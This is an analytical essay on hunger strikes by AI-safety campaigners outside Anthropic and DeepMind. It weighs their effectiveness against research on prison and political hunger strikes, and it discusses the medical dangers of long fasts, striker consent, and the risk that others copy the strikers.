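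Other hunger strikers seem to do better. *Starving for change*, by Scanlan and colleagues, used cases from the New York Times, The Economist and Keesing's, a record of world news. It found that strikes were typically small and brief, as the AI strikes were, and relatively successful against the state. Delmas's estimate that nearly half of prison strikes succeed comes from the same data.

That rate is probably too high, because newspapers don't report hunger strikes at random. In an invented example, prisoners hold 1,000 hunger strikes and win something in 100 of them. Reporters cover 80 of the successes, which tend to be long and dramatic, but only 100 of the 900 failures. A researcher working from newspapers would find 80 successes in 180 strikes, or 44%, when the real rate was 10%.

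Newspapers may miss many hunger strikes that appear in medical records. In *Characteristics of Inmates Who Initiate Hunger Strikes*, Reeves, Tamburello and colleagues (2017) found 292 hunger strikes in one American state's prisons between January 2005 and September 2015. Of these, 71% lasted three days or less, and the New York Times is unlikely to have reported many of those. The success rate also depends on what counts as a hunger strike. Delmas notes that American prisons generally start recording one after three days without food, and French prisons after seven.

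The identity of the target also matters. In *Achieving justice by starvation*, a master's thesis at the University of Bergen, Hagesæter (2014) sorted strikes reported in the media by whether they ended in concession, surrender, death or a forced end. Coalition governments were more willing to concede, and strikers had slightly better chances in countries that were not democracies. Hagesæter also found that states learn from earlier strikes how to avoid deaths. Companies may learn too, and Anthropic could have learned from Reichstadter that it can stay silent for thirty days without obvious harm to itself.

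### Why prisons sometimes give way

Scanlan told The Nation, in *Starving for Justice*, that no target wants to be blamed for a death, and that strikers typically win concessions once death becomes a real possibility. Prison officials are particularly afraid of a death because they are responsible for keeping the striker alive. Shah's article in The Conversation, *Inmates’ hunger strikes take powerful stands against injustice*, quotes an American official at Guantánamo Bay in 2005 who said "We don't want a Bobby Sands" out of fear that a dead detainee would become a hero.

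Shah's other examples show how much depends on public reaction. Israel agreed to free Hisham Abu Hawash, whom it had held without charge, after he had fasted for 141 days. Palestinians had been protesting for days, and fears were growing of unrest if he died. In 2021 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fasted for 24 days while demonstrators clashed with police. Officials then let his own doctors treat him but kept him in prison.

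Even an enormous hunger strike can fail if those in power don't fear the consequences. The Nation reports that some 30,000 California prisoners joined a hunger strike against solitary confinement in 2013. Governor Jerry Brown refused to negotiate, and the remaining strikers stopped after two state legislators promised a hearing. The magazine points out that the prisoners did not belong to a political movement that could frighten the government. Reichstadter was not a prisoner and had no crowd behind him that might riot if he died, so it isn't surprising that Anthropic could wait.

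*Prison Hunger Strikes in Palestine* (2023), an International Center on Nonviolent Conflict study based partly on interviews with former strikers, found that prison authorities typically reverse their concessions later. A few concessions have lasted. On the fourth day of a strike in 1970, prisoners refused to keep calling their guards "my lord", and the term has not come back.

The same study separates success, meaning that the authorities met the demands, from "efficacy", which includes raising awareness and building solidarity. It concludes that none of the strikes it discusses failed completely, because all of them at least raised awareness. This standard is too easy to meet. AI campaigners who adopted it would learn little about whether to hold another strike, because any strike that people hear about would count as partly successful.

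A failed strike can also leave the strikers worse off. One former prisoner recalled that about 9,000 Palestinians fasted for 19 days in 2004 and achieved nothing. The authorities used the defeat to withdraw concessions made in earlier decades, and another prisoner said nobody went on hunger strike again until 2012. The AI strikers had no earlier concessions to lose, and their failures in 2025 did not deter Callender.

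### The Palestine Action strikes

A hunger strike in British prisons began in November 2025, a few weeks after Reichstadter finished his first fast at Anthropic. It involved eight people awaiting trial over protests connected with Palestine Action. The government had banned the group as a terrorist organisation in July 2025. Four of the eight were accused of breaking into a site belonging to Elbit Systems, Israel's largest weapons maker, and four of trespassing at an air force base and vandalising planes. It was the biggest hunger strike in British prisons since the Irish one of 1981. One of them, Heba Muraisi, fasted for 73 days.

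The strikers wanted the courts to grant them immediate bail, the prisons to stop censoring their messages and the government to lift the ban, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site that openly sympathises with them. David Lammy, the justice secretary, refused to meet them, although medical experts and members of Parliament urged action. When Umer Khalid, the last of the eight, ended his strike in January 2026, the ban was still in force and supporters were still asking for bail.

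Several of the others had stopped earlier that month, after the government turned down an Elbit subsidiary for a $2.7 billion contract. If the strike influenced that decision, it won far more than the AI strikers have. But the strikers' choice to stop shows only that they welcomed the news. A government considers many other things when choosing a contractor, and this one refused to meet the strikers.

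There is a much stronger case that Khalid's hunger strike led to the concessions he won. He had muscular dystrophy and had gone 17 days without food and three without water when hospital staff told him he would probably die within 24 hours unless he accepted treatment. He accepted it, and ended the strike after Amy Frost, the governor of Wormwood Scrubs prison, agreed to meet him. After the meeting, the prison gave him letters and clothes it had withheld and lifted restrictions on his visitors that had been in place since July.

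Frost could make these small concessions because the prison controlled nearly every detail of Khalid's life. She had a strong reason to make them because the prison was responsible for a man who might die the next day. But she had no power over the ban, and his being in custody was not enough to persuade the ministers who did. Khalid concluded that the government did not care whether the strikers died.

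Reichstadter ended his first fast after getting a meeting with the person in charge, which was all he needed. Amodei could have granted him one just as easily but had less reason to, since he wasn't withholding Reichstadter's letters and no doctor would call him at night about Reichstadter's health.

### Press attention

The AI strikers have much more to show in press coverage. While he was still fasting, Trazzi wrote that Business Insider had published two pieces and that he had given three other interviews in the past 24 hours. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, he also lists coverage by The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News. The Ukrainian press covered Callender's fast within a week. These articles were about the fasts, so reporters could hardly have written them without the fasts. One or two people on a pavement got a lot of coverage for their effort, especially compared with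 the PauseAI demonstration that Trazzi had found easy to ignore.

The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who suspected Reichstadter of courting other radicals had expected much less. They thought almost all the attention to the fast would come from effective altruists and rationalists (an overlapping online community that has long worried about AI), who were already open to the message. They argued that AI safety was not about to become a major public issue and that Anthropic wasn't even the most famous company neglecting it.

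The commenter's forecast was too pessimistic about the press. It may still be right about readers, who can scroll past a story about a hunger strike in The Telegraph as easily as on a forum. The commenter also underestimated how quickly the public would turn against AI, but the public didn't necessarily come to share the strikers' fear of extinction. In a 2025 Seismic poll cited by Transformer, extinction ranked last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

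Samin told Trazzi at the time that American media rarely cover hunger strikes widely, and that he would change his mind somewhat if a story went viral in the United States "with a good message". American outlets did write about the fasts, but none of the coverage on record clearly met that condition. There are no readership figures to show that any of the stories spread far beyond people who follow technology news.

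Samin worried that people would learn only that someone was very scared, and a chalkboard with a day count does tend to give that impression. But TechSpot's report on Callender also explained what Anthropic had told its investors about the dangers of AI and what it had said in June about models that might build their successors. Readers drawn by the hunger strike got a fair summary of the reasons for it. This was about the best coverage the strikers could have got from a single article, and Callender's long list of conditions helped a lot by giving the reporter something to explain.

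The attention hunger strikes attract also fades. In 2013, according to The Nation, hunger strikers at Guantánamo forced President Obama to address the prison again after he had ignored it for months, and he released two men to Algeria. The prison then dropped out of discussion in Washington again. The two AI hunger strikes outside Anthropic each brought a burst of articles, but they were fourteen months apart, with much other AI news in between.

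### Public opinion

Nobody seems to have measured whether the fasts changed what people think about AI, and national polls are too coarse to show such an effect. Transformer's earlier article on AI safety as a mass movement reports that 72% of Britons told the Ada Lovelace Institute that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in its 2023 survey. But almost all of the time between the two surveys passed before anyone fasted.

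The closest experimental evidence comes from *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020). It reports six experiments, three of them preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data. Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site, gives a total of 3,399 participants. Participants said how much they supported movements that used milder or more extreme tactics. The causes ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion, and the extreme tactics included blocking highways and vandalising property.

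In all six experiments, participants gave less support to movements that used extreme tactics. In five, they also gave less support to the cause itself, largely regardless of their politics or what they already thought about the issue. In the last three experiments, the researchers traced the drop in support to observers' judgment that the extreme actions were immoral, which made them feel less emotional connection with the protesters and so identify with them less.

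It is doubtful how far this applies to a hunger strike. The researchers count an action as extreme if people see it as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. Chaining OpenAI's front door fits that description, but fasting quietly beside Anthropic's doesn't, because the harm falls on the protester. Onlookers may therefore be less inclined to condemn him, but they could still fail to identify with him because they can't imagine doing the same. The forum commenter who saw Reichstadter's fast as delusional self-harm reacted in roughly this way, without thinking that Reichstadter had hurt anyone else.

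Extreme protests can also raise concern about a problem while reducing support for the movement. Nylund and colleagues found both effects in experiments on climate protest, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), along with an increase in people's intention to act. This differs from the usual result in the earlier experiments, perhaps because worrying about a problem is not the same as backing a movement's cause. A similar result would, on balance, be good for the AI strikers. Reichstadter would presumably accept being seen as a crank if people also came to think that somebody ought to stop the companies.

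Nylund's team planned to test next whether a protest's effect depends on how much the target seems to deserve it, since participants may not have held the fossil fuel company in the study particularly responsible for climate change. Anthropic is plainly responsible for its own models, which should help the strikers, but its reputation for caution may not help them.

James Ozden, who has reviewed protest research for Social Change Lab, makes a different objection to the 2020 experiments, set out in the notes *Feinberg et al., 2020*. An experimenter makes sure that every participant reads about a protest, whether mild or extreme, but outside the laboratory most people never hear about the mild one.

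Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people hear about a polite rally for an AI pause and it wins over 3% of them, a gain of 300 supporters. A hunger strike reaches 200,000 people, wins over 1% and puts off 0.5%, for a net gain of 1,000. The rally is six times as effective per person and would do much better in a laboratory experiment, but the hunger strike gains more than three times as many supporters. If the strike instead puts off 1.5%, it loses a net 1,000 supporters, and further coverage increases the loss. Ozden's objection therefore helps the strikers only if hearing about a fast makes people slightly more sympathetic on average, and no one has measured whether it does.

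### Helping the moderates

A fast might also change how people see the rest of the movement. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, told Transformer that this "radical flank effect" can help everyone who works on an issue by making it more prominent, or it can tarnish the whole movement, particularly if the confrontational activists are violent.

Her example of a helpful flank is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the blockades, and the group said it had not achieved its goals. But Social Change Lab, in its research, credits the group with greatly raising the profile of insulation, after which more moderate groups won real changes in policy.

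If the AI fasts worked like this, PauseAI or whoever is talking to legislators would benefit, even though the strikers could look like failures at the time. People whose protests failed have a motive to believe this theory, so it needs evidence, such as officials who agreed to meet PauseAI after reading about a fast. None has turned up. Trazzi's acquaintance thought the London fast had more or less worked as a publicity stunt, but he feared it had the opposite effect by making public campaigning about AI look more like Stop AI, which he didn't want.

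The timing may favour the strikers. Feinberg's team suggested that a little-known movement might consider more extreme action at first and become more moderate later to keep the support it wins. The campaign for a pause was fairly obscure in September 2025 but less so by November 2026, when Callender sat down outside a company whose share sale was already in the news.

### Recruitment

There is good evidence that Reichstadter recruited at least one person. Trazzi wrote that he didn't think he would have been outside DeepMind without Reichstadter's example. Trazzi's plan was mainly that if he fasted, others might too, and Sheremet soon did. Fourteen months later, Callender also had company for at least a few days.

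Trazzi went on to make a documentary and to organise the march on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. Reichstadter's month-long fast therefore probably helped the movement more by turning Trazzi into an organiser than by influencing any passer-by. But Trazzi was a former AI researcher who already shared his worries about the technology, so his case does not show that a fast can win over strangers.

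The march wasn't very big either. Transformer puts the crowd between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly men and nearly all white. It could still have been the largest AI safety protest in American history, as Trazzi said, since there had been few large ones. Eight months later, more than 100 people came to the rally on the day of Anthropic's share sale. Two crowds of uncertain size aren't enough to show a trend, and the share sale gave people an added reason to attend the second event.

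Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that rich men in San Francisco's technology industry talking about extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. If he is right, the strikers' problem is their message, and delivering it in a more sympathetic way will have limited effect.

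The Irish hunger strike of 1981 shows how much larger the effect on recruitment can be. According to Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013), ten men died without winning any concessions from the British government, but more people then joined the IRA and the international press became more sympathetic. Voters had elected Bobby Sands to Parliament during his hunger strike. However, the strikers belonged to an established movement with deep support in its own community, and the increase in recruitment followed ten deaths, which no AI campaigner should want to repeat.

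### The review that never quite happened

Samin's broader complaint was that the strikers had no good explanation of how refusing food would make AI safer. He had talked to Reichstadter before the first fast and came away thinking that Reichstadter just saw it as the right thing to do in such an emergency. Samin called this "vibe-protesting". He asked anyone considering a similar protest to spend at least five minutes thinking about how it was supposed to work, and he argued that campaigners could learn what a hunger strike would do by studying past movements instead of trying one.

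Someone replied that it was perfectly reasonable to think that the risk of extinction had to become a subject respectable people could discuss, and that a fast might help most while hardly anyone else was doing it. Trazzi said he had thought about it a good deal and believed his fast was having the intended effect.

Samin is right that campaigners should look at the record first, but the record mostly concerns prisoners and governments, or large crowds. Another participant in the discussion, who had reviewed the evidence on large nonviolent protests, put the chance that they work at about 90% but was very uncertain about hunger strikes because they are so different. The reviewer thought many people underestimate protest in general, and Samin also expects large, well-run protest movements to be capable of a lot. They disagree mainly about how confident anyone can be that a few people fasting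 outside a company will fail. The reviewer's uncertainty on this seems better founded than Samin's confidence, but it doesn't justify fasting, because a person who is going to damage his health should have better grounds than the absence of studies.

Trazzi had offered to review the results at the end of 2025. Someone else in the discussion scheduled an email for 20 December to remind them both, and Samin invited Trazzi to post predictions in the meantime. There is no sign that he did. On 8 January 2026 he instead released his documentary, with a post that mentioned the press coverage and the support from inside DeepMind.

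Those are real results, but a film by one of the strikers isn't a review of whether the strike worked. A review would have needed a standard set in advance, such as at least one DeepMind employee raising the idea of a pause at a staff meeting, or 1,000 people writing to their representatives through a link on Trazzi's page. Without one, Trazzi could count any outcome as the one he had hoped for.

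### An experiment that could settle part of it

Researchers could test how hunger strikes affect public opinion fairly cheaply. They would randomly divide people into four groups and give each group a news article of the same length. One group would read about something unrelated. The other three would read the same argument that AI might cause a catastrophe, but one group would see it on its own, one as the message of a rally, and one as the message of a man on the twelfth day of a fast.

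Afterwards, all participants would say how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether they support a law to pause AI development, and what they think of the protesters. Offering them a longer article on the risks would also show whether a fast makes people look into the arguments, as its defenders hope. The researchers should repeat the questions a month later, because an effect that disappears by then is of little use to a campaign for a treaty.

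The groups would have to be large. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, a common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is:

number per group = 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (difference)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of five percentage points at the usual standard of statistical significance, a study needs 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 across four groups. Detecting a difference of two points would take 10,000 people per group. The six experiments on extreme protest averaged fewer than 600 participants each, although a study can detect a difference with fewer people if it uses a rating scale instead of yes-or-no answers.

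The study could also help show whether a fast is an appeal to conscience or moral blackmail. The researchers would ask participants separately whether Anthropic should meet the striker's demand and whether its work is dangerous. If the article about the fast made people more worried about AI and more likely to read on, that would support the strikers' view that they are appealing to conscience. But if it made people want the company to give in without making them more worried about AI, they would be responding to his hunger.

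To answer Ozden's objection, another group of participants could see a page of headlines and open whichever they liked. If five times as many people opened the story about the fast as the one about the rally, the researchers could give the fast's effect on each reader five times the weight. They would still need to count how often editors run each kind of story in real coverage.

An online survey can't show how a hunger strike affects employees of the company it targets. To measure that, researchers would have to survey the staff anonymously before and during a strike, and compare those who pass the striker every day with those who work from home or in another city. The company would have to agree, and its leaders might not want to know the results.

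## The risk to the striker and to imitators

A survey of newspaper readers might show that a fast changes minds about AI, but the fast could still be unfair to the person who goes hungry. Reichstadter and the others chose to fast, and adults are entitled to take serious risks for things they believe in. But hunger may affect a striker's judgment about when to stop, and people who are less likely to survive a fast may copy it.

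### Why a long fast is dangerous

A person who stops eating uses up the body's stored sugar within two or three days, as Gétaz, Rieder and colleagues explain in *Hunger strike among detainees* (2012), a guide for doctors. The body then lives mainly on fat, with some protein. When the fat runs out, the body breaks down its own muscles and organs very quickly.

Many strikers would be dangerously ill before then. Too little salt in the body can disturb the heartbeat, too little vitamin B1 can damage the brain, and the kidneys can fail. *The physiology of survival* reports that complete starvation usually kills within 40 to 60 days, most often through infection, organ failure or cardiac arrest. Gétaz's team found that serious complications and deaths occur especially from the fortieth day, but that some come early and without warning. According to *Acute Cardiomyopathy in a Prisoner on a Hunger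 Strike*, doctors know less about how a fast of a few weeks affects the heart than about the effects of chronic malnutrition.

The danger depends heavily on the person's starting condition. Lean people have smaller reserves, older people are at greater risk, and illnesses such as diabetes can bring on a crisis much sooner. Wei and Brendel (2010), in *Psychiatry and Hunger Strikes*, note that people who are already unwell can die as early as three weeks into a fast. So nobody can tell from another person's fast how long they would last. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days, while Trazzi, 16 years younger, fainted within about a week. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who was 71, sat with Reichstadter and said she might fast too.

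How a striker feels is also a poor guide to the risk. The Los Angeles Times's *The science of hunger strikes* (2013) describes three public fasts by Thomas Mahany, a stonemason and Vietnam veteran. During the first, he grew weaker for several days, then woke on the sixth with plenty of energy. His body had switched to burning fat, but he wasn't recovering, and he was later so weak that he had to rest halfway up a flight of stairs.

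Eating again after a long fast can also kill. During the fast, the body's cells run short of minerals such as phosphate, even when blood levels look normal. Food then triggers a surge of insulin, which moves these minerals from the blood into the cells. The sudden drop in the blood can stop the heart or the lungs. Doctors call this refeeding syndrome, and it usually appears within four days of the first food. Gétaz and colleagues list the return to food after more than two weeks without it among the reasons to consider a hospital stay. Reichstadter had fasted for about twice that long, so he was still in danger after he announced that he had stopped. There is no public record of the medical care he had when he began to eat.

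### Consent on the first day and in the fourth week

Daniel Fessler, an evolutionary anthropologist, argued in 2003 that starvation also changes people's minds and moods. Some changes clearly leave a striker unable to make decisions, and doctors can then follow instructions that the striker gave earlier. Fessler thought impulsiveness and aggression were a harder problem, because a striker who has become more impulsive may still be competent in the medical sense but is more likely to starve to death. He told the Los Angeles Times that the cause may be a fall in serotonin, a chemical that carries signals in the brain, and that the resulting aggression may once have helped hungry people compete for food.

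Suppose a hunger striker decides on the first day to stop as soon as a doctor is worried about his heart. On the twenty-fifth day, she tells him that she is. He is furious with the company, and with her for seeming to take its side, so he carries on. He can explain the risk to her accurately, and she would probably have to judge him competent. But the fast he agreed to would have ended that day, so it is hard to say that his original consent covers continuing.

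The evidence that this happens is weaker than the argument. Fessler relied partly on an experiment at the University of Minnesota in 1944 and 1945, in which about three dozen conscientious objectors ate far too little for six months. Some of these pacifists began to have violent fantasies, and at least one seriously injured himself. Lederman and Voo (2021), in *The Minnesota Starvation Experiment and Force Feeding of Prisoners*, argue that the experiment was unethical and had significant scientific shortcomings, so people should be wary of citing it, or Fessler, to justify force-feeding. The scientific shortcomings, unlike the ethical ones, are a reason for caution about the results. Six months of eating too little also differs from a few weeks of eating nothing. Mahany, who had gone without food entirely, said he was "too tired to get angry."

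*Starvation and Caloric Restriction in Adults* (Stevenson and Francis, 2023) finds that fasts of less than a week have limited effects on thinking, mostly making people pay more attention to food. Hunger is therefore unlikely to have distorted Trazzi's judgment much. The effect on a striker's judgment is less certain by the fourth week of a fast. Nothing on record suggests that Reichstadter had lost his judgment by then, but there is also no sign that a doctor was checking.

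### Why doctors respect a refusal to eat

The risk to Reichstadter did not justify making him eat. The World Medical Association, in its declaration as revised in 2017, tells doctors to respect a competent person's refusal of food even when the harm is predictable, and considers force-feeding a competent striker never ethically acceptable. If the striker later loses the ability to decide, an earlier refusal generally still counts, unless the doctor has good reason to doubt that it was voluntary or the situation has since changed radically.

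The declaration also partly answers Fessler. Under it, doctors should ask strikers every day, in private, whether they want to continue and what should happen if they can no longer communicate, so a striker isn't bound by what he said on the first day. Gétaz's team add that putting wishes in writing can lock a striker into an extreme position, even though he may change them at any time. A promise made to reporters could easily have the same effect.

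Not everyone accepts the Association's rule. According to *The Role of Doctors in Hunger Strikes* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights has found that force-feeding can be compatible with a state's duty of protection when it saves a life. But that dispute is about people in custody, and so far no one has fasted against AI while in custody.

The medical test of competence also helps answer a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who said Reichstadter's fast looked like delusional self-harm. *Redesigning Prison Healthcare* asks whether a person can understand, remember and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. Even a psychiatric diagnosis does not by itself prove that someone lacks competence, and Reichstadter's fear of AI is weaker evidence still, since many experts share it. People can respect his right to refuse food and still tell him that he is making a mistake,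 as an acquaintance told Trazzi.

### Fasting where nobody is in charge

The Association wrote its declaration mainly for prisons and detention centres, which have doctors on hand and a legal duty to look after the people they hold. *Ethical challenges in health care during collective hunger strikes* (Haselwarter, Kuehlmeyer and Wild, 2024) examines strikes in public or occupied places, where care is mostly improvised.

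In one hunger strike, 45 undocumented migrants in Belgium occupied a building and took only sweetened drinks for 64 days. Volunteer doctors, nurses and medical students checked them regularly and sent those in critical condition to hospital. In another, about 50 asylum seekers in a German city square gave up water as well as food. Many collapsed, and the police cleared the camp on the fourth day without water. Nobody died in either strike, but no study followed the strikers to check for lasting damage.

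According to Haselwarter and colleagues, one advantage of a public strike is that strikers can choose doctors they trust. But a volunteer who sympathises with the cause may find it hard to act only as a doctor. Giving a striker painkillers for his headaches relieves his suffering but may also help him go on harming himself. Some strikers may secretly ask her for food or a way out, while the rest of the group wants everyone to continue. The Belgian volunteers faced some of this pressure, according to *Between Sympathy, Fascination, and Powerlessness*. They respected the strikers' decision but doubted whether it was truly autonomous, partly because group pressure affected whether people followed medical advice.

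The AI strikers fasted alone or in very small groups, so they probably faced less of that pressure. But a lone striker has fewer people nearby to tell him he is talking nonsense. Wei and Brendel think a group is more likely than one person to keep an accurate view of reality, even though its members may press one another to continue.

The AI strikers also seem to have had less medical care than the migrants in Belgium. Trazzi wrote during his fast that he was watching his own health and that some medics at King's Cross, near DeepMind's office, would help quickly "if anything extreme was to happen". That arrangement would have helped only once he was already in trouble. He did faint, but he then stopped on medical advice and came out of it reasonably well. Shadrach reported having planned for emergencies and being in a manageable state of mental health, and asked people to trust this without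 asking specific questions. Strikers don't owe strangers their medical history, but their own assurances can't replace an independent doctor.

If a striker collapses on a pavement, whoever is nearby has to respond. At Anthropic that could easily be the lobby guard, who never agreed to that responsibility.

### Do limits spoil the protest?

Setting a limit on a fast weakens its threat, but Mahany's experience suggests that officials may still respond. By his own account, his life was never in danger. In 1970, after he had spent 29 days outside the White House protesting against the American incursion into Cambodia, he and a fellow protester got a meeting with Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. He ended a second fast in 2009 when officials let him join discussions about a policy that kept soldiers in the military after their contracts had expired. He got roughly what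 Reichstadter wanted from Amodei, but one person's experience shows only that such a response is possible.

Other protesters have set much stricter limits. Medical Independent's *Dual loyalty conflicts in medicine* (2018) describes a strike by Polish doctors in which colleagues monitored the participants and healthy volunteers replaced anyone whose condition caused concern. Two doctors in London fasted for only 24 hours in support of health service whistleblowers. These strikers could show their sincerity without asking anyone to watch them waste away. A limit therefore weakens a fast more as moral blackmail than as an appeal to conscience.

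A limit also helps with consent, because the striker sets it before hunger can affect his judgment. The man with the worried doctor would have been better protected by a friend who had promised to hold him to his word. Sheremet's three weeks and Parker's four days were easy to check. But an end date doesn't make a fast safe, and Trazzi needed to stop well before three weeks.

Callender's health thresholds could catch such an illness early. TechSpot calls that condition "pretty sensible" but does not list the thresholds or say who would tell him he had crossed one. If he alone decides, he may be judging his condition when hunger makes him most inclined to continue. The thresholds are also hard to reconcile with his remark that he could go 40 days or more, since serious complications and deaths become more common by then. By the tenth day he and Pho were discussing his risk of dying. Publishing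 the thresholds and letting a doctor apply them would make his fast easier to defend and would remove only some of the pressure on Anthropic.

Shadrach's promise not to fast to death has a different weakness, because it makes an exception if superintelligence is less than a year away. A life would then depend on a forecast, and forecasts in this field change quickly. The exception would also mean dying at the start of what Shadrach believed to be the most important year in history, when a campaigner would be most useful.

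Samin made a similar point to the strikers in 2025, writing that the movement did not need martyrs and that they could do more if they ate and slept well. Someone replied that they would die to reduce the risk of extinction even by a small percentage and that the maths was trivial. The maths is not trivial, because a death could also raise the risk. Suppose a striker's death would lower the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. Among eight billion people, that would save 80 lives on average. But if the death was equally likely to raise the chance by the same amount, perhaps by making the campaign look unhinged, the average benefit would be zero, and the striker's life and any future work would be lost.

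Another participant in that discussion wanted a firm rule against sacrificing one's life, because so many people have martyred themselves for nothing. This participant especially feared that suicidal people would use the danger of AI as a reason to die instead of getting help. That is a strong argument for saying publicly, at the start of any fast, that nobody should die for it.

### Copying a hunger striker

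The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that even drawing attention to Reichstadter's fast did harm, because if people who worry about AI admired him for it, others would hurt themselves to be admired too. The commenter therefore downvoted the post about him, reported it to the moderators and argued that the forum should not make such behaviour visible.

As predicted, others copied him within days. Trazzi and then Sheremet began fasting in London, and Trazzi hoped to inspire more people to join.

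The commenter was less clearly right about why people copied the striker. Trazzi said he wanted to support an ally. He may also have enjoyed the attention, but the imitators didn't behave like people competing to suffer most, and so far their protests have mostly been milder than the original. Sheremet and Parker set limits, and Trazzi went home when doctors told him to. The people who joined Callender's Thanksgiving "non-meal", as Davis calls it, gave up one dinner.

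That is reassuring only about the people who fasted in public. Someone who copied Reichstadter alone at home, perhaps with an eating disorder or a heart condition, would not appear in any news report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a healthy striker has a 1% risk of lasting harm and inspires three people who each have a 2% risk because they are less fit or less prepared. The imitators' combined expected harm would be six times the striker's. They would have made their own choices, but the striker could have foreseen that some people would follow him, and he could not have known anything about their health.

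One critic of Trazzi's plan also objected to fasting as a way to get others to join. If the recruits were no more willing to die than he was, the companies could ignore them too, and if they were more willing, he would have drawn them into a greater risk than he was taking himself. Strikers in the same place may also encourage one another to continue, which is why Gétaz's team advise hospitals against putting more than one on the same ward.

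Preventing imitation would not justify hiding the fasts. Reichstadter was making a political demand, and a forum that deleted every mention of him would have prevented people from criticizing him as well as copying him. What strikers and reporters praise probably matters more. A board that counts the days without food makes the thirtieth day look like a greater achievement than the seventh. When Trazzi announced that he had fainted and was going home, would-be imitators could see a committed campaigner stop after about a week.
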